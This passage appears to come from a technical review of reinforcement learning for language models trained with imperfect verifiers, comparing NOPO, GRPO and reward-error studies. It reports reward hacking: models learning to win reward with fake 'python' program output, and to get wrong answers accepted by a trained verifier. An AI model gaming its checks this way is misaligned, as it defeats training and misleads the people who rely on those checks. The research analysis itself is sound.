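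Before the model has changed, these penalties are the same as the ones Dr. GRPO gives failures, so NOPO starts out as Dr. GRPO without the rewards for successes. NOPO penalizes each failure more heavily when failures are rare, which is safer here because a refuted answer is almost certainly wrong.

Xu, He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models using only partial checks, then graded them with full test suites or answer keys. For code, the partial checks were the public tests. For ZebraLogic's puzzles, a program checked the format and the allowed values without using the clues. For OlympiadBench's mathematics problems, the starting model checked the answers for errors. The table shows the 4B model's results in percent.

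| Benchmark | Successes that were wrong, before training | Wrong answers caught | GRPO, pass@16 | Weighted-REINFORCE, pass@16 | NOPO, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | 64.5 | 87.9 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 20.7 | 91.3 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 24.0 | 89.2 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic) | 73.0 | 34.8 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 46.3 | 12.5 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

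NOPO gained least on OlympiadBench, where the verifier caught few errors, and it fell slightly behind GRPO on that benchmark with the 8B model. The final tests used the same problems as training, but the gains carried over to other problems. After training on CodeContests, NOPO averaged 29.5% on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model.

Which method does better depends on the number of attempts. On CodeContests, GRPO had a pass@1 of 37.2% and NOPO 26.9%, but at 512 attempts NOPO reached 67.0% and GRPO 48.5%. The untrained model scored 25.0% with one attempt and 51.1% with 512. LiveCodeBench showed the same pattern, except that NOPO's pass@1 was slightly below the untrained model's.

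Xu, He and colleagues take this as evidence that NOPO expands what the model can solve, but greater randomness could explain part of it. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the less likely tokens, which limits the variety of the untrained model's answers. They report that entropy can diverge in long runs dominated by penalties, and tested the last checkpoint saved before it diverged.

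Ignoring successes doesn't by itself stop the model from learning to pass weak tests. On fresh rollouts, negative-only and positive-only training have the same average update, so they push the model equally towards passing the tests, whether or not its programs are right. NOPO's gains must therefore come from its prompt weights, its limit on suppression, or differences in noise and in the age of the data. For the 4B model trained on TACO, scaling by the unrefuted share raised average pass@16 on other programming benchmarks from 38.5% to 41.4%.

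False successes may also do less harm than the argument for NOPO suggests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5B model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests or a much larger set. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, averaged over five seeds. Most of the wrong programs that passed were ones the model could already write before training, and they didn't become more common over 400 steps. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

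### Which mistakes cost more

False acceptances seem to do more harm than false rejections. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added each kind of error separately and at random while training a 1.5B model with GRPO. Over three seeds, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 48.4% to 47.8% with 10% false rejections and to 46.8% with 10% false acceptances. Pass@32 fell by 0.8 points with false rejections and 2.4 points with false acceptances. This may be because the model gives more wrong answers than right ones on hard prompts, so false acceptances corrupt more labels than false rejections at the same rate.

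The difference between false rejections and false acceptances grows when a model can learn what triggers the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier designed to make consistent mistakes. When it rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models learned to write the same answers without that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", they learned to earn the reward with fake program output and almost stopped solving the problems.

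In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, 1B models trained using four variants of GRPO with different weighting rules averaged between 49.7% and 53.7% over two seeds. Two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. The 4-point range between variants is more than twice that, but two seeds are too few to show whether the difference between variants is real.

Changing the verifier mattered far more. The accuracies in the next table were measured on the test problems using random sampling, so they aren't comparable with the figures for the four variants.

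| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 18.3 | – |
| Exact checker | 44.4 | 100% |
| 10% of marks flipped, two seeds | 42.1 and 45.9 | 91% and 106% |
| Format check only, two seeds | 26.0 and 22.5 | 30% and 16% |

The format check accepts any answer in the right layout, so it shows the harm from extreme false acceptance. Random flips cause both false acceptances and false rejections, and no run tested false rejections alone. The study also provides little evidence about rare failures, because with 10% flips and a true pass rate of 44%, only about 8% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

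The study's explanation for the harmless flips, that GRPO's division by the standard deviation exactly cancels the shrinkage they cause, is partly wrong. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is (1 − a − f) divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. On an evenly split prompt, that standard deviation stays at one half, so flipping 10% of the rewards shrinks the gap by 20%. Adam's rescaling could still make up for most of that.

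### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Some reward errors can speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by how they change the growth of the true reward. In the simplest version of its model, an answer's logit grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, so the logit of a common, mediocre answer can grow faster than that of a rare, excellent one.

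For example, suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 0.30 and a true reward of 0.5, the best answer has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and every other answer has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084. If the mediocre answer is wrongly given a reward of 0, its logit shrinks slowly while the best answer's grows at 0.0099, so the error is beneficial. Rewarding the mediocre answer too generously would be harmful, even if its reward stayed below the best answer's.

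An error is usually benign if the answer's assigned reward is below the model's initial average, because such an answer wouldn't gain probability anyway. Shang and colleagues exclude answers that deserve the highest reward from this result, so it doesn't apply to correct answers that were rejected. An error is also benign if the answer is very unlikely to begin with. That could cover a checker that always rejects one unusual way of writing the right answer, since the model loses only that phrasing. But their guarantee requires extremely low probabilities, and a phrasing used 2% of the time is far too common.

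### Matching the weight to the label

These results support weighting each label by how trustworthy it is, which depends on the task and the pass rate. With rule-based checkers in mathematics, successes are reliable but rare failures are doubtful. A trainer could cap the penalty on those failures or check them again. Rechecking takes little extra compute because it involves only rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected answers, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But a second verifier will also accept some wrong answers, and in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the model in training learned to get wrong answers accepted by a verifier they had trained specifically to check answers.

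If the unit tests are valid, rare failures can keep their full weight, and rare successes need checking. But the tests may not be valid. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 62% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Suppose a verifier catches every wrong answer but also rejects a fraction f of correct ones. A rejected answer is then more likely to be correct than wrong once the true pass rate exceeds 1/(1 + f), which is 98% when f is 2% and 88% when f is 14%. Since f can change as the model improves, a trainer should measure it during the run on the model's own answers, especially on nearly solved prompts.
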